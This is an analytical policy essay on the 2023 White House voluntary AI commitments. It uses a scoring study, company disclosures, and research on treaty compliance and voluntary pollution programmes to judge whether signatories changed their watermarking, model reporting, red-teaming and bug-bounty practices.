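The cluster of announcements in February 2024 came nearly seven months after the signing, and that year's elections in the United States and many other countries explain the timing better than the pledges do. Companies signed the AI Elections Accord, in which they promised through 2024 to support ways of identifying realistic AI images, such as C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks. Like the White House text, the accord named methods that its signatories had already developed. Companies also faced legal pressure to label AI content. China already had labelling rules, and the EU AI Act requires companies to make AI-generated images and sound detectable by machine.

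The best argument that the White House pledge mattered is economic. *Bravo to AI companies that agreed to voluntary commitments*, a letter published by the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that watermarks can drive users away. A firm that writes its marketing copy with AI may not want readers to know, and search engines might rank marked content lower. No company wants to be the only one watermarking its output, so a joint promise removes some of the pressure to leave the watermark out.

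This argument makes sense for text, but the pledge covers only images and sound. Google, Microsoft and Midjourney had announced image labels without waiting for a joint promise, probably because a mark that viewers cannot see has few drawbacks for them. So the White House got agreement on the content where companies had the least reason to refuse, and left out text, where a joint promise could have done the most good.

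The high scores for watermarking are consistent with this. Even without the points that companies got by default, watermarking was the best-kept of the eight pledges, though the newsletter writer had expected it to be hard. The leading companies had already decided to do it.

As of 2026, the harder problem is getting people to see the labels. Sims, in *Google is making AI images easier to create*, reports that Google is bringing SynthID and C2PA checks to its search engine and Chrome, which would let ordinary users check an image without special tools. Fakes are also becoming harder to spot by eye, and a missing label doesn't show that an image is real, because the tool that made it may not add labels or the image may have lost its metadata.

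### Did reports on models become fuller?

Companies promised to publish a report with every significant new model within the scope of the commitments. The report should describe what the model can do, where it fails, its effects on society such as bias, and the results of safety tests and of testers' attacks on the model.

The format is older than the pledge. Researchers at Google proposed the model card, a short document listing a model's intended uses, limits and test results, in 2018. In 2022, OpenAI published a "system card" for its image generator DALL-E 2 that also covered the safeguards around the model. The reports on GPT-4 and Llama 2, which described red-teaming, also came out before the signing. These examples support Kahn's point that companies were mostly publishing such reports already.

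A pledge could still have made later reports more complete. Wang and colleagues split the promise into seven indicators, and the individual marks show where companies stood at the end of 2024:

| What the company reports | Six leading labs | Other ten signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 6 | 10 |
| Limitations | 5 | 7 |
| Appropriate uses | 5 | 7 |
| Inappropriate uses | 6 | 9 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 | 0 |
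| Risks to society | 4 | 3 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 3 | 2 |

Companies earned 55 of the 64 possible marks for the top four rows, which cover roughly what any customer would want to know before buying a product, but only 17 of 48 for the bottom three. None of the ten signatories outside the leading labs earned the mark for reporting safety evaluations, the part of the pledge that would most obviously have required something new from a company with no safety reports.

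The two companies with the clearest records of reporting before the signing did not obviously improve. OpenAI's GPT-4 report has a section on the model's limitations, but the researchers found no adequate account of limitations for o1, the company's flagship in December 2024. They counted only limitations specific to the model, not those of AI in general. Meta had published adversarial test results for Llama 2, but the researchers gave it no credit for such results on Llama 3.3. That comparison is a little unfair to Meta, since Llama 3.3 was an update and the company had written more about the earlier Llama 3. Even so, both companies had gaps 17 months after promising to report on these subjects.

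On the first anniversary of the commitments, MIT Technology Review similarly concluded that they had brought better red-teaming and watermarks but "no meaningful transparency or accountability".

The closest thing to a repeated measurement is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford. It scores AI developers on 100 indicators, from a model's training data to its effects on society, so it covers far more than the pledge does. The first edition came out in October 2023, three months after the signing, which is too late for a baseline. The average score rose from 37 then to 58 in May 2024, but the rise can't simply be credited to the commitments. For the second edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports on themselves, and the companies disclosed a good deal that they had never published before. Much of the rise came from the researchers asking specific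 questions and publishing the answers, which the White House never arranged to do. The average fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition, although the researchers had changed the indicators and the list of companies by then.

Microsoft is the best evidence that the pledges changed public reporting. In July 2023, it promised to publish a yearly report on its responsible AI programme, and it delivered the first in May 2024. *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (Hutson and Crampton, 2025) introduced the second. The pledge did not require these reports, which cover a company's whole programme rather than a single model, and Microsoft's *Providing further transparency on our responsible AI efforts* described the promise as going "beyond" the White House commitments. But Microsoft made the promise in the same month as the signing and compared it with the commitments, so the signing may well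 have prompted it. The other leading labs made the same pledge, and if the signing had generally encouraged companies to report more, we would expect several of them to have made similar additions.

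## Did companies that were behind catch up?

Microsoft had a responsible-AI programme to report on when it signed. Many other signatories had published much less, so if the pledges changed behaviour, the change should be largest there. Ten signatories fall outside the leading labs. Inflection, a start-up that made a chatbot called Pi, signed in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September:

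- Adobe, which makes design software
- Cohere, which sells language models to businesses
- IBM
- Nvidia, the chipmaker
- Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies
- Salesforce, which makes software for managing customers
- Scale AI, which prepares data and tests models for other AI developers
- Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion

Apple signed on 26 July 2024.

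By the end of 2024, these ten companies had little to show on red-teaming and bounties, the two practices that most clearly set the leading labs apart. The scoring study by Wang and colleagues has three indicators for red-teaming and two for bounties, and the ten companies together earned seven of a possible 50 marks. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned five between them for red-teaming, and Adobe and Inflection earned one each for bounties.

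Those seven marks still make the pledges look more effective than they were, because all five for red-teaming are based on things the companies did before they signed. At most two of the seven can be for a practice the pledge started.

| Company | Practice | Before or after signing | Does the company credit the pledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Internal AI red team | Before: described in June 2023 | No, the description is older than the pledges |
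| Nvidia, Stability AI, Scale AI | Public red-teaming event | Before: agreed by May 2023, held in August | No, they agreed before the pledges existed |
| Cohere | The same event | Before: August 2023 | Unclear |
| Adobe | Bug bounty extended to its image generator | After: May 2024 | Gave general reasons, such as building trust |
| Salesforce | 19 internal and two external red-teaming exercises | Unclear: counted up to September 2024 | Lists them as progress on the pledge |
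| IBM | Red-teaming by staff volunteers and an outside firm | Unclear: described in 2024 | Unclear |
| Inflection | Invitation-only pilot bounty | Unclear: described in 2023 | Unclear for the bounty |
| Apple | Bug bounty extended to its AI cloud | After: by the end of 2024 | Unclear |
| Palantir | No red-teaming or AI bounty found | None | None |

### Marks from a hacker convention

Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned their marks for outside testing through the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge at DEF CON. Robust Intelligence's *Observations from the Generative Red Team Challenge at DEF CON* (2023), published on 17 August, dates the event to the week before. The four companies signed the commitments about a month after the event.

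Three of the companies had agreed to take part in public testing of AI models long before they made the pledges. On 4 May 2023, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023) named Nvidia and Stability AI among the developers that would let the public test their models, and Scale AI as the company building the testing platform. Talks on the pledges were just starting then, so the pledges cannot explain why these three took part.

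Cohere's case is less clear. The White House did not name it in May, and neither did the organisers in a list that the news site Rappler quoted, so it probably joined the event later. It may have done so after reading the July text, but the event had official backing and several of Cohere's rivals were taking part, which was probably reason enough to join.

The 2023 DEF CON event was also a poor match for the companies' September pledge to draw on independent experts for every major new model in scope. Wang and colleagues scored Cohere on Command R+, Nvidia on Nemotron-4 340B and Stability AI on Stable Diffusion 3.5. These models all came out in 2024, so nobody at the event could have tested them. According to Nvidia's *Strength in Numbers*, the company had entered NeMo, its toolkit for building language models, and NeMo Guardrails, which restricts what a chatbot will discuss.

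Scale AI's mark is the hardest to defend. It supplied the platform on which hackers attacked other companies' models. It also tests models for other developers before release, and it red-teamed GPT-4 for OpenAI. Yet more than a year after Scale AI promised to do the same for its own flagship product, the defence system Donovan, Wang and colleagues found no published account of anybody red-teaming it.

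### Nvidia's red team

Nvidia's mark for internal testing is based on a blog post. *Introduction to the NVIDIA AI Red Team* (Pearce and Lucas, 2023) described the team on 14 June 2023, five weeks before the White House published the pledges and three months before Nvidia signed. Google's report on its own AI red team came out in July. Nvidia wasn't behind on this practice, even though its overall score is well below Google's.

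Nvidia's team combined data scientists with security staff who specialise in attacking systems. Nvidia wrote that it looked for technical flaws that let somebody compromise a system, model behaviour that damages the company's reputation, and breaches of regulations. The practice scenarios in its post include a storage folder left open to the public, personal data in a training set and a person who consistently gets past content filters. The team also considered how people might abuse a model, which Nvidia described as unfamiliar to many security specialists.

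The post does not mention biological or chemical weapons, the first danger on the pledge's list. If the pledge had changed Nvidia's red-teaming, the change should appear in its coverage of these weapons. But Wang and colleagues did not give Nvidia the mark for covering the listed dangers because they found too little on weapons and hacking, and they still cited the June 2023 post. They also found no weapons tests in the 2024 technical report on Nemotron, though the report earned Nvidia a mark for publishing red-teaming results.

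Nvidia's red-teaming has grown since then. In a later post, Nvidia calls red-teaming by people a critical part of its decisions to release models and says the findings go into each model's documentation. Its free toolkit, garak, tests for more than 120 categories of weakness. Using test results in release decisions goes beyond the pledge, which did not cover those decisions. Nvidia also writes that this kind of testing of language models began in 2023 and quickly became common across the industry. That trend is a simpler explanation for the growth than the pledge, which committed Nvidia to less than it now does.

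### Adobe's bounty

Adobe is the best example of a later signatory doing something new. It already had a bug bounty, and on 1 May 2024, nearly eight months after signing, it extended the programme to Firefly, its image generator, and to its Content Credentials labels. Rewards for critical flaws went up to $10,000 (Crouse, 2024, *Adobe Adds Firefly and Content Credentials to Bug Bounty Program*). Invited researchers could start at once, and Adobe planned to open the new categories to everyone in the second half of the year.

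Adobe followed up that summer by turning its public scheme for reporting flaws, which had paid nothing, into a paid bounty. Until the end of the year, it offered an extra 10% for valid reports on Firefly or Content Credentials. It later widened the bounty to more of its AI features. Adobe's published list of eligible products includes both Firefly and Content Credentials.

This closely fits the pledge, which companies could fulfil by adding AI systems to an existing bounty. The timing also fits, and records of the earlier programme don't include Firefly. Adobe's explanation was more general. In its announcement, reprinted in Digital Terminal's *Adobe Teams Up with Ethical Hackers for AI Tool Security*, Adobe cited its many years of work with security researchers and its wish to encourage fresh ideas and build trust. When it widened the bounty again, it wrote that AI brought "a new class of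 security challenges" that needed specialist knowledge.

The timing has other plausible explanations. Google and Microsoft had opened AI bounties the previous October, so by May 2024 Adobe was following an established practice. Adobe also had a strong interest in protecting Content Credentials, which are supposed to prove where a picture came from, because an attacker who could forge them would damage its case for the labels. Like the other companies' security bounties, Adobe's covered flaws in its own software. The announcement offered rewards for "bugs specific to our implementation" of the two products, which would not obviously cover a user who gets Firefly to make a harmful picture.

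The delay also weakens the case that the pledge was responsible. In September 2023, the White House announced that the companies had chosen to undertake the commitments "immediately". Adding a product to an existing bug bounty is one of the easier steps on the list, but Adobe didn't do it until May 2024.

### Salesforce, IBM, Palantir and Apple

Salesforce published more about its pledges than any other later signatory. In a white paper on its White House commitments, it reported progress on all eight, including 19 internal and two external red-teaming exercises. Salesforce described this work as a subset of its wider efforts and traced its investment in ethical AI back more than a decade, so the work may not have resulted from the pledge. On another page, Salesforce listed signing the commitments among its dealings with governments, separately from the internal office that guides its AI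 work.

The number of exercises doesn't show when they began, and some of the 21 may predate September 2023. Salesforce gave the same figures, as of September 2024, in a report published through the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, which serves a separate G7 code of conduct. The company could present all the exercises as evidence for both voluntary schemes. It also reported spending more than $23 million on its bug bounty and described bounties as a good way to catch harms that pre-launch testing missed. That suggests the bounty covers at least some AI products, though Wang and colleagues gave it no mark because they found no clear statement that it did.

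IBM's case is similar, but less detail is available. It had staff volunteers and an outside firm attack its Granite models, and its 2024 technical report gives red-teaming results. It earned no marks for the red-teaming itself, because it did not explain how the outside firm worked or show that the volunteers covered the required dangers. The documents date from 2024, so IBM may well have started this after signing, but they do not show what it was doing in 2022.

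Wang and colleagues found no evidence of any red-teaming at Palantir or of internal red-teaming at Cohere. Stability AI's notes on Stable Diffusion mention red-teaming but don't make clear whether staff or outsiders did it. These companies may have done more in private. But the pledge on public reporting covered the results of safety tests on new models, and none of the ten companies published tests for severe dangers that met the study's standard.

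After signing, Apple extended its bug bounty to cover Private Cloud Compute, the servers that process some of its customers' AI requests. Wang and colleagues gave Apple no marks for this because the bounty covered the computing system but not the AI. That seems harsh, since they gave OpenAI full marks even though its bounty excluded problems with the models. A more generous scorer could count Apple as a second company that extended a bounty after signing. Apple had its own reasons to extend it, because it had promised to keep users' requests private and a flaw in the system would undermine that promise.

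### What was left of Inflection

Inflection, which signed alongside much larger companies, published an article on its safety work, "The precautionary principle: partnering with the White House on AI safety", and later a frontier safety policy. It described a safety team that tried to break its models, outside experts commissioned to do the same, and growing work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. This was more than most of the September signatories had published, but it did not give enough detail to earn marks for red-teaming.

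In March 2024, eight months after Inflection signed the commitments, its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, left to run Microsoft's consumer AI business and took much of the staff with him. Inflection continued under new management and turned to selling AI to businesses. Its commitments remained in place, but many of the people who had negotiated them and were supposed to carry them out had moved to Microsoft, another signatory. The text of the commitments doesn't cover such a case.

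The departures also make Inflection's marks hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues scored companies up to the end of 2024, but their sources for Inflection's bounty and the authority of its safety team are from 2023. Inflection is one of only two companies with the mark for an empowered safety team, and that mark is based on a description written before the departures. The pilot bounty may or may not have continued after them. Inflection's record is therefore weak evidence about whether a small company would have caught up if its staff had stayed.

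### Pledges that did not fit

A company can also score badly because a promise has little to do with its business. In the September text, the White House acknowledged that companies have different responsibilities depending on their roles in developing AI, and that how each commitment is managed depends on what each system can do. It did not specify which pledges applied to which kinds of company. Palantir, which mostly builds software around other firms' models, could reasonably have concluded that red-teaming was its suppliers' job.

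The new scope clause limited the pledge to models stronger than the signer's best one at the time. For Salesforce, Wang and colleagues took their evidence on capabilities and limitations from a 2023 report on the XGen-7B model. If XGen-7B was already the company's most advanced model in September 2023, the pledge did not cover it.

The poor fit also raised scores, because companies got default marks for pledges that did not apply to them. Of the ten companies' 122 marks, 31 are defaults: four each for the seven companies whose flagships did not make images or sound, and three for Palantir on model weights. So about a quarter of their marks required nothing from them. But a company also can't catch up on a promise that doesn't apply to it, so missing red-teaming is a more serious gap at Cohere and Stability AI, which build and release their own models, than at Palantir.

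### Companies that never signed

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download, offers the clearest comparison with the later signatories. In May 2023 the White House named it, Nvidia and Stability AI among the developers joining the DEF CON event. Nvidia and Stability AI later signed the commitments and earned marks for taking part. Hugging Face never signed, but it had agreed to do everything those two signatories did on that practice.

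Midjourney and Stability AI both make image generators, but only Stability AI signed the commitments. Stability AI received credit for watermarking, based on a 2023 document, because it added Content Credentials to its service. Midjourney announced labels for AI images in May 2023. An announcement is weaker evidence than a working feature, but Midjourney's shows that a company could promise labels without signing.

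Apple signed the commitments a year after they were introduced, and only after launching Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. Its 2024 technical report describes red-teaming with internal and external participants, and some of that work probably came before Apple signed. If so, Apple was already using outside testers, and signing formalized an existing practice.

Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral are the non-signatories that people mention most often, but they are poor controls. Both were founded in 2023, so neither has a record from before the pledges. Both also signed the Seoul commitments, a newer voluntary pledge on severe risks, in May 2024. Cohere, IBM and Inflection did too, but the other seven later signatories and laggards, including Adobe and Nvidia, were not among the first 16 companies to sign. If xAI or Mistral published a safety policy afterwards, the Seoul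 commitments would be a more obvious reason than the White House ones. Wang and colleagues scored only White House signatories, so their study has no comparable score for either company.

### What before-and-after data would add

Even if the signatories scored higher than other companies, self-selection could explain the whole gap. Distinguishing self-selection from an effect of the pledges requires measurements of both groups before and after the signing.

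In an invented example, two of ten future signatories have a bounty that covers AI in June 2023, and so does one of ten similar companies that never sign. By the end of 2024, the counts are five and two. The signatories gained three bounties and the others gained one, so the pledge could account for about two. If the others had also gained three, the pledge would probably explain none of the growth, although the signatories would still be ahead because they started ahead. Economists call this method difference in differences. It works only if the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the pledge, so the companies need to resemble each other. Cohere and Mistral would be a sensible pair by type of business, but Mistral has no record from before 2023.

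Indices from outside the White House process could have supplied the earlier measurement. Ranking Digital Rights, a non-profit, has scored telecommunications and technology companies since 2015 on how well they respect users' rights, but nobody had built up a comparable record for AI companies by 2023. Wang and colleagues trace the first scoring of major AI companies to a study that year by Bommasani and others, which rated them against the European Parliament's draft of the EU AI Act. Its rubric had different aims from the pledges, but repeating the study with the same questions would have been informative. The Foundation Model Transparency Index first came out a month after the September signing, too late to serve as a baseline for the companies that signed then.

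A researcher could still build a rough baseline by applying the same 30 indicators to archived company pages from before May 2023, since Wang and colleagues published their criteria and sources. Hugging Face and Midjourney would be worth scoring as well as the signatories. The results would be imperfect because companies may have published more over time without doing more. Even so, a large jump by the later signatories that similar companies did not match would be real evidence that the pledges had an effect.

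Without that, the claim that the pledges pushed companies that were behind to catch up rests mainly on Adobe, with Apple and Inflection as weaker possibilities. The leading labs had less room to improve but made at least as many visible changes after signing. Google and Microsoft opened AI bounties in October 2023, and Amazon credited the commitments for a watermark that November. By the end of 2024, more than a year after signing, IBM, Cohere and Stability AI had neither announced a public AI bounty nor published tests for severe dangers, which suggests the pledges weren't pushing companies hard.

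## What does the pattern of kept and unkept pledges say about voluntary commitments?

By the end of 2024, the signatories had mostly kept the parts of the commitments that matched what they were already doing, and most of the companies that started behind had stayed behind. Political scientists have debated a similar pattern in treaties. In the early 1990s, several researchers found that countries usually comply with the treaties they sign, even though hardly anyone punishes violations, and concluded that international agreements need little enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion, arguing that compliance is high because most treaties require only modest departures from what countries would have done without them.

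Their example is a school board member who has cut music funding and wants to know whether the cut did any harm. She goes to 15 concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75% less than before, and 15 in a district that made no cuts. She counts about the same number of mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money. But orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier pieces, which a count of mistakes won't show. Countries also choose which treaties to negotiate, so a good compliance record may only show that they picked promises they could keep.

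### Shallow and deep promises

Downs and colleagues define the **depth** of an agreement as how far it requires the parties to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what the parties would have done, so Downs and colleagues suggest using either the parties' behaviour when they signed or the trend in that behaviour up to then as a rough substitute. Depth describes only what an agreement requires, and the parties may do more or less than that.

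Suppose a country would charge a 50% tariff without a treaty. If it signs a treaty that caps the tariff at 50% and complies, the treaty has changed nothing. If it instead signs a treaty with a 20% cap and lowers the tariff only to 35%, it has broken its promise, but the treaty has cut the tariff by 15 points. Scoring the country on kept promises would give it full marks for the first treaty and none for the second, even though only the second lowered the tariff.

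The scores for the White House pledges have the same weakness. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but customers would have demanded that anyway, so the promise required almost no change. Testing a model for every danger on the White House's list required much more change from most of them, and only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the mark. In principle, the red-teaming pledge, with an average score of 35%, could have changed more than the watermarking pledge, with an average of 92%. But the evidence that can be dated doesn't support that, because the later signatories earned their few red-teaming marks for things they did before they signed.

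The same pledge also required more change from some companies than from others. The promise to test whether a model can copy itself required nothing new from OpenAI but would have required new work from Meta. The companies whose pledges went furthest beyond their past practice often had the least evidence of keeping them.

The pledge on model-weight security is harder to classify. It has the lowest average score, as we would expect of a deep pledge, but its wording is shallow because it ties the standard to each company's existing practice. A low score alone does not show that a pledge was demanding.

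Downs and colleagues also explain why agreements without enforcement tend to be shallow. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100% consider cutting them together. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. The countries will keep to a 5% cut if each threatens to answer cheating with two periods of high tariffs. They won't keep to a cut deeper than about 37%, even if each threatens to end cooperation forever.

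The White House made no comparable threat. A company that broke a pledge risked bad press and possibly some attention from the FTC. It also had little to fear from the other signatories. In a trade agreement, each country loses when the other cheats, but OpenAI does not obviously lose anything if Cohere skips its red-teaming. The model would therefore lead us to expect the pattern in the scores, where companies kept the promises that required little of them and often neglected those that would have required more.

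### Can a shallow promise still hold companies to it?

Even a promise that only describes current practice might keep those who made it from abandoning that practice later. Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, made the best-known case for this, using Article VIII of the treaty that governs the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Countries that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign transactions, such as imports and interest. Acceptance is voluntary but permanent. The IMF does not pay countries to accept, and it does not often punish those that break the rule.

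According to Simmons, accepting the article makes it harder for a government to reverse its policy. The government becomes subject to a clear written standard, which the IMF's board interprets. IMF staff consult the government regularly, so violations become visible. Investors, lawyers and other governments also gain grounds for complaint. She found that countries that had accepted the article were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than those that had not, after allowing for differences in their economic circumstances.

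The White House pledges were loosely worded, nobody had the job of interpreting them, and no staff visited the companies. But the pledges did give outsiders grounds for complaint, and Transformer, MIT Technology Review, and Wang and colleagues all used the text to criticise companies. Such criticism is probably the main way the pledges could have constrained anyone.

Simmons also found that governments were more likely to comply when their neighbours did. She attributed this to competition, since investors can take their business to a country with better rules but tend to forgive a violation that every country is committing. AI companies may likewise have responded to one another more than to the text of the commitments. They opened bounties and labelled images at about the same time as their rivals, and when several of them neglected self-replication tests, none looked unusual.

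### Does signing only reveal who was already willing?

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed Simmons's data, which cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. She suspected that self-selection explained much of the result. In the raw figures, countries that had accepted the article restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations, or 26%, and the others did so in 1,326 of 1,746, or 76%.

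Much of that difference existed before countries accepted the article. In the four years or so before they accepted it, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. This is unsurprising, because the IMF generally urged countries to accept only after they had removed most of their restrictions. In von Stein's terms, the treaty screened for countries already willing to comply more than it constrained them.

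Statistical controls can remove some of the bias from self-selection, but only for factors that researchers can measure. A government's enthusiasm for open markets, which no data set records, could lead it both to sign and to comply. Von Stein used a model that estimates how strongly such hidden factors link the two decisions. This reduced the estimated effect of signing from 27 points to about 13 for countries in the second year after their last restriction, and the effect faded quickly after that. She concluded that the commitment itself did little to constrain governments.

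Simmons and Hopkins (2005) disputed this in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, arguing that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time. Governments that don't intend to comply will avoid signing, but even willing signers may be tempted to back out in a bad year. Simmons and Hopkins also argued that the treaty could cause some of the good behaviour seen before signing, if governments improve their policies in preparation. They found that correcting for hidden factors alone lowered the estimated effect by only about four points, and that most of the gap between von Stein's estimate and Simmons's came from other modelling choices, such as how von Stein dealt with time. When they matched signers with similar non-signers, their estimate was close to Simmons's original one.

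Companies may have made some changes before July 2023 to prepare for the pledges, so not everything they did before then should count as existing practice that the pledges wrote down. That is a fair objection, but it covers just a couple of months because the White House talks began only that May.

The other reason is that the pledges also seem to have been poor at screening for companies likely to comply. A country that accepted Article VIII had usually done most of the work already, but half of the AI signatories had no bounty that clearly covered their AI, and nine of the 16 earned no mark for testing models with their own staff. Simmons and Hopkins expect treaties to screen because signing takes effort from a government, such as building political support at home. Signing the White House pledges took a company very little effort. A company's signature was therefore weaker evidence of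 its intentions than a country's, and it gave the company less reason to change.

### Did voluntary pollution programmes change anything?

Environmental agencies have run programmes like the White House commitments for decades, long enough for economists to measure their effects. The best-studied American case is the 33/50 Program. In 1991, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Companies faced no penalty for refusing or dropping out. The EPA also assured them that refusing would bring no extra scrutiny (Innes and Sam, 2008). Those that joined got certificates and good publicity. About 1,300 companies joined, and they accounted for more than 60% of the targeted releases.

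By the EPA's figures, the country reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. But the EPA measured the cuts from 1988, three years before the programme existed. A factory that released 100 tonnes in 1988 and had already cut this to 70 when the EPA's letter arrived would have needed to cut only three more tonnes to meet the 1992 goal. Legal limits also contributed to the cuts, since the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, and the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act were restricting some of the same chemicals.

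Economists have since disagreed about how much of the fall the programme caused:

- Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the chemical industry from 1991 to 1993. After correcting for the kinds of company that chose to join, they found that joining led to a significant fall in toxic releases.
- Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, looked at invited companies in 19 industry groups from 1991 to 1995. They attributed the decline to an independent trend.
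- Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, compared 2,034 factories whose parent companies had all joined. Factories that made their own commitment did not cut releases more than those that left it to the parent company.
- *How Voluntary Environmental Programs Reduce Pollution* covers about 12,000 plants. Participants adopted more measures to prevent or treat pollution while the programme ran, but after it ended in 1995 they kept their lead only in recycling, recovery and treatment.

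The 2011 comparison would miss the effect of a promise that led a company to clean up all its factories, because it compares a company's factories with one another. A 2009 study by Bi and Khanna also included factories whose owners never joined, and found that participation reduced releases. The later study by Vidovic and Khanna is still useful because they tested whether a promise alone has any effect when the factory that makes it gets no publicity, and they found that it did not.

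The chemical industry started its own programme, Responsible Care, after the gas disaster at Bhopal in India in 1984. Andrew King and Michael Lenox are usually cited for a 2000 study reporting that its members cut pollution no faster than other chemical companies. Members joined partly to repair the industry's image, and a company can start to benefit from a better image on the day it joins.

Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*, a review of case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan, includes several programmes in which meeting the target and changing behaviour turned out to be quite different things:

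| Programme | Measured against its own target | Measured against what would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 33/50 (US) | Met a year early | Studies disagree |
| Industry climate declaration (Germany) | Most commitments met five years early | In cement, efficiency improved about as fast as in the previous two decades |
| Climate Change Agreements (UK) | Emissions well below targets in the first two years | Modest effect |
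| Energy efficiency agreements (Denmark) | No numerical target | Cuts of 2 to 8% |
| Climate Wise (US) | Companies chose their own actions | Little or no effect, and none visible after two years |

Denmark is the clearest case of a real effect. Its government gave energy-intensive companies a rebate of nearly 100% on a carbon tax if they agreed to have an energy audit and make every improvement that would pay for itself quickly enough. Companies that didn't follow through had to repay the whole rebate. But the savings were modest and came mostly in the early years. The upper estimate comes from a study with few companies in it.

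The review's estimated effects range from zero to 28% across all its cases, and are less than 10% for the energy programmes. The programmes with the weakest incentives had the weakest results, but the difference was small, and incentives had more effect on how many companies joined than on how much each one did. The White House pledges offered much the same formal recognition for work already under way that, according to the review, attracted some companies to 33/50.

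Clearer goals seem to help. Darnall and Sides pooled the results of nine earlier studies and, according to EPOnline's *Study* (2008), linked the disappointing results of voluntary programmes partly to weak goals. Darnall added that companies outside the programmes may set themselves stronger goals, and that specific, challenging goals lead to better performance. By that reasoning, pledges that ask companies to "prioritize" research or "work toward" sharing information may be less effective than more specific ones.

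We should be careful about applying this to AI. Pollution is measured in tonnes and a factory can cut it by 10%, whereas a company either has a bounty or doesn't, and nobody has a unit for how thoroughly it red-teams its models. But the comparison probably makes the White House pledges look stronger than they were, because 33/50 had numerical targets and a list of named chemicals. Economists with that much data still disagreed 20 years later about whether 33/50 worked, so it is unsurprising that nobody has measured the effect of these looser pledges.

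### What use is a promise to do what you already do?

Downs and colleagues wrote that nothing was wrong with shallow agreements in themselves. They objected only to treating such agreements as proof that deeper ones would work. A pledge that records what companies already do could still be useful.

Simmons argues that a voluntary pledge may make a practice harder to drop, even if signing it changes no behaviour at the time. The best test is whether companies kept up practices they had reason to abandon, and the early signs were mixed. OpenAI described GPT-4's limitations more fully before it signed than it later described o1's. The companies had also promised to empower their trust and safety teams, but Harris (2024), in *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, told a Senate subcommittee that such teams had shrunk dramatically across the industry in two years. He had worked on two of these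 teams at Meta and said neither still existed. Harris was campaigning for binding rules, and some of the cuts he described came before the signing, but his account still suggests that the pledge was not protecting these teams.

A pledge may also help the FTC act against deception, and here a shallow promise may be more useful than an ambitious one. If a company that already tests whether its models can help with biological weapons says so when it signs, quietly stopping would make that statement false. Proving that a company had failed to "prioritize" something would be much harder. The legal value of the pledges therefore depends on their most specific parts, which fewer companies could show they were keeping.

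There is also a practical argument for voluntary measures. Wang and colleagues point out that they let companies try different ways of meeting a goal, free companies from designing everything around legal risk, and can apply across countries with different laws. In 2023, there was no agreed method for testing whether a model could help make a weapon, so a law requiring a specific method could have locked in a bad one. This argument supports voluntary commitments only for a limited period, and only if companies publish what they tried so that lawmakers can learn from it.

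### How much did later rules take from the pledges?

Governments drew on the pledges to different degrees in three later texts. The executive order of October 2023 turned parts of two pledges into legal duties by requiring developers of the most powerful models to tell the government their red-teaming results and how they were protecting their model weights. On watermarking, it only told officials to study the methods and write guidance, and it did not require companies to publish reports or offer bounties. The reporting duty still went well beyond the pledges because companies could not opt out. Wang and colleagues note that the government later rescinded the order, while the voluntary commitments were not undone.

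The G7 published its code of conduct for AI developers on the same day as the order. All eight pledges, including the ones on bounties, watermarks and using AI on the world's greatest challenges, have a counterpart among the code's 11 points. The code also covers subjects the pledges left out, such as personal data and international technical standards.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 borrowed the most from the White House pledges. Their list of current best practices for companies to implement repeats the eight pledges in the same order and in much the same words. The new part of the Seoul agreement was the risk frameworks, which did not come from the White House text and visibly shaped Amazon's later testing.

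Copied wording is good evidence that the pledges influenced later documents, but weaker evidence that they influenced law, because the G7 code and the Seoul commitments were also voluntary. The United States helped negotiate both, so its officials would probably have pushed for similar points without the pledges. The pledges did supply a text that leading companies had already accepted, which must have made those negotiations quicker.

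### Do voluntary pledges give an illusion of action?

Wang and colleagues worry that a public promise can make a company seem to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. Some evidence supports this. Most people saw the pledges in fact sheets that left out the scope clause, so they could easily have believed that companies had agreed to test every model. Companies also described their own progress more generously than the researchers scored it.

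Pollution researchers have documented the same problem. According to Vidovic and Khanna, Kim and Lyon found that companies' voluntary reports to the American government on cutting greenhouse gases were biased in the companies' favour, and that the reported cuts might be greenwash. Vidovic and Khanna therefore used emissions data that factories were legally required to report. No such data exist for AI safety. Even Wang and colleagues, who are sceptical of companies' claims, relied entirely on documents that the companies chose to publish.

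The other worry is that pledges delay laws. A few days after the pledges were announced, Ee and O'Brien wrote that it remained to be seen whether they would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". Environmental campaigners have long suspected voluntary programmes of blocking regulation, sometimes with reason. According to Resources, Japanese business associations adopted a climate plan in 1997 partly to avoid mandatory limits.

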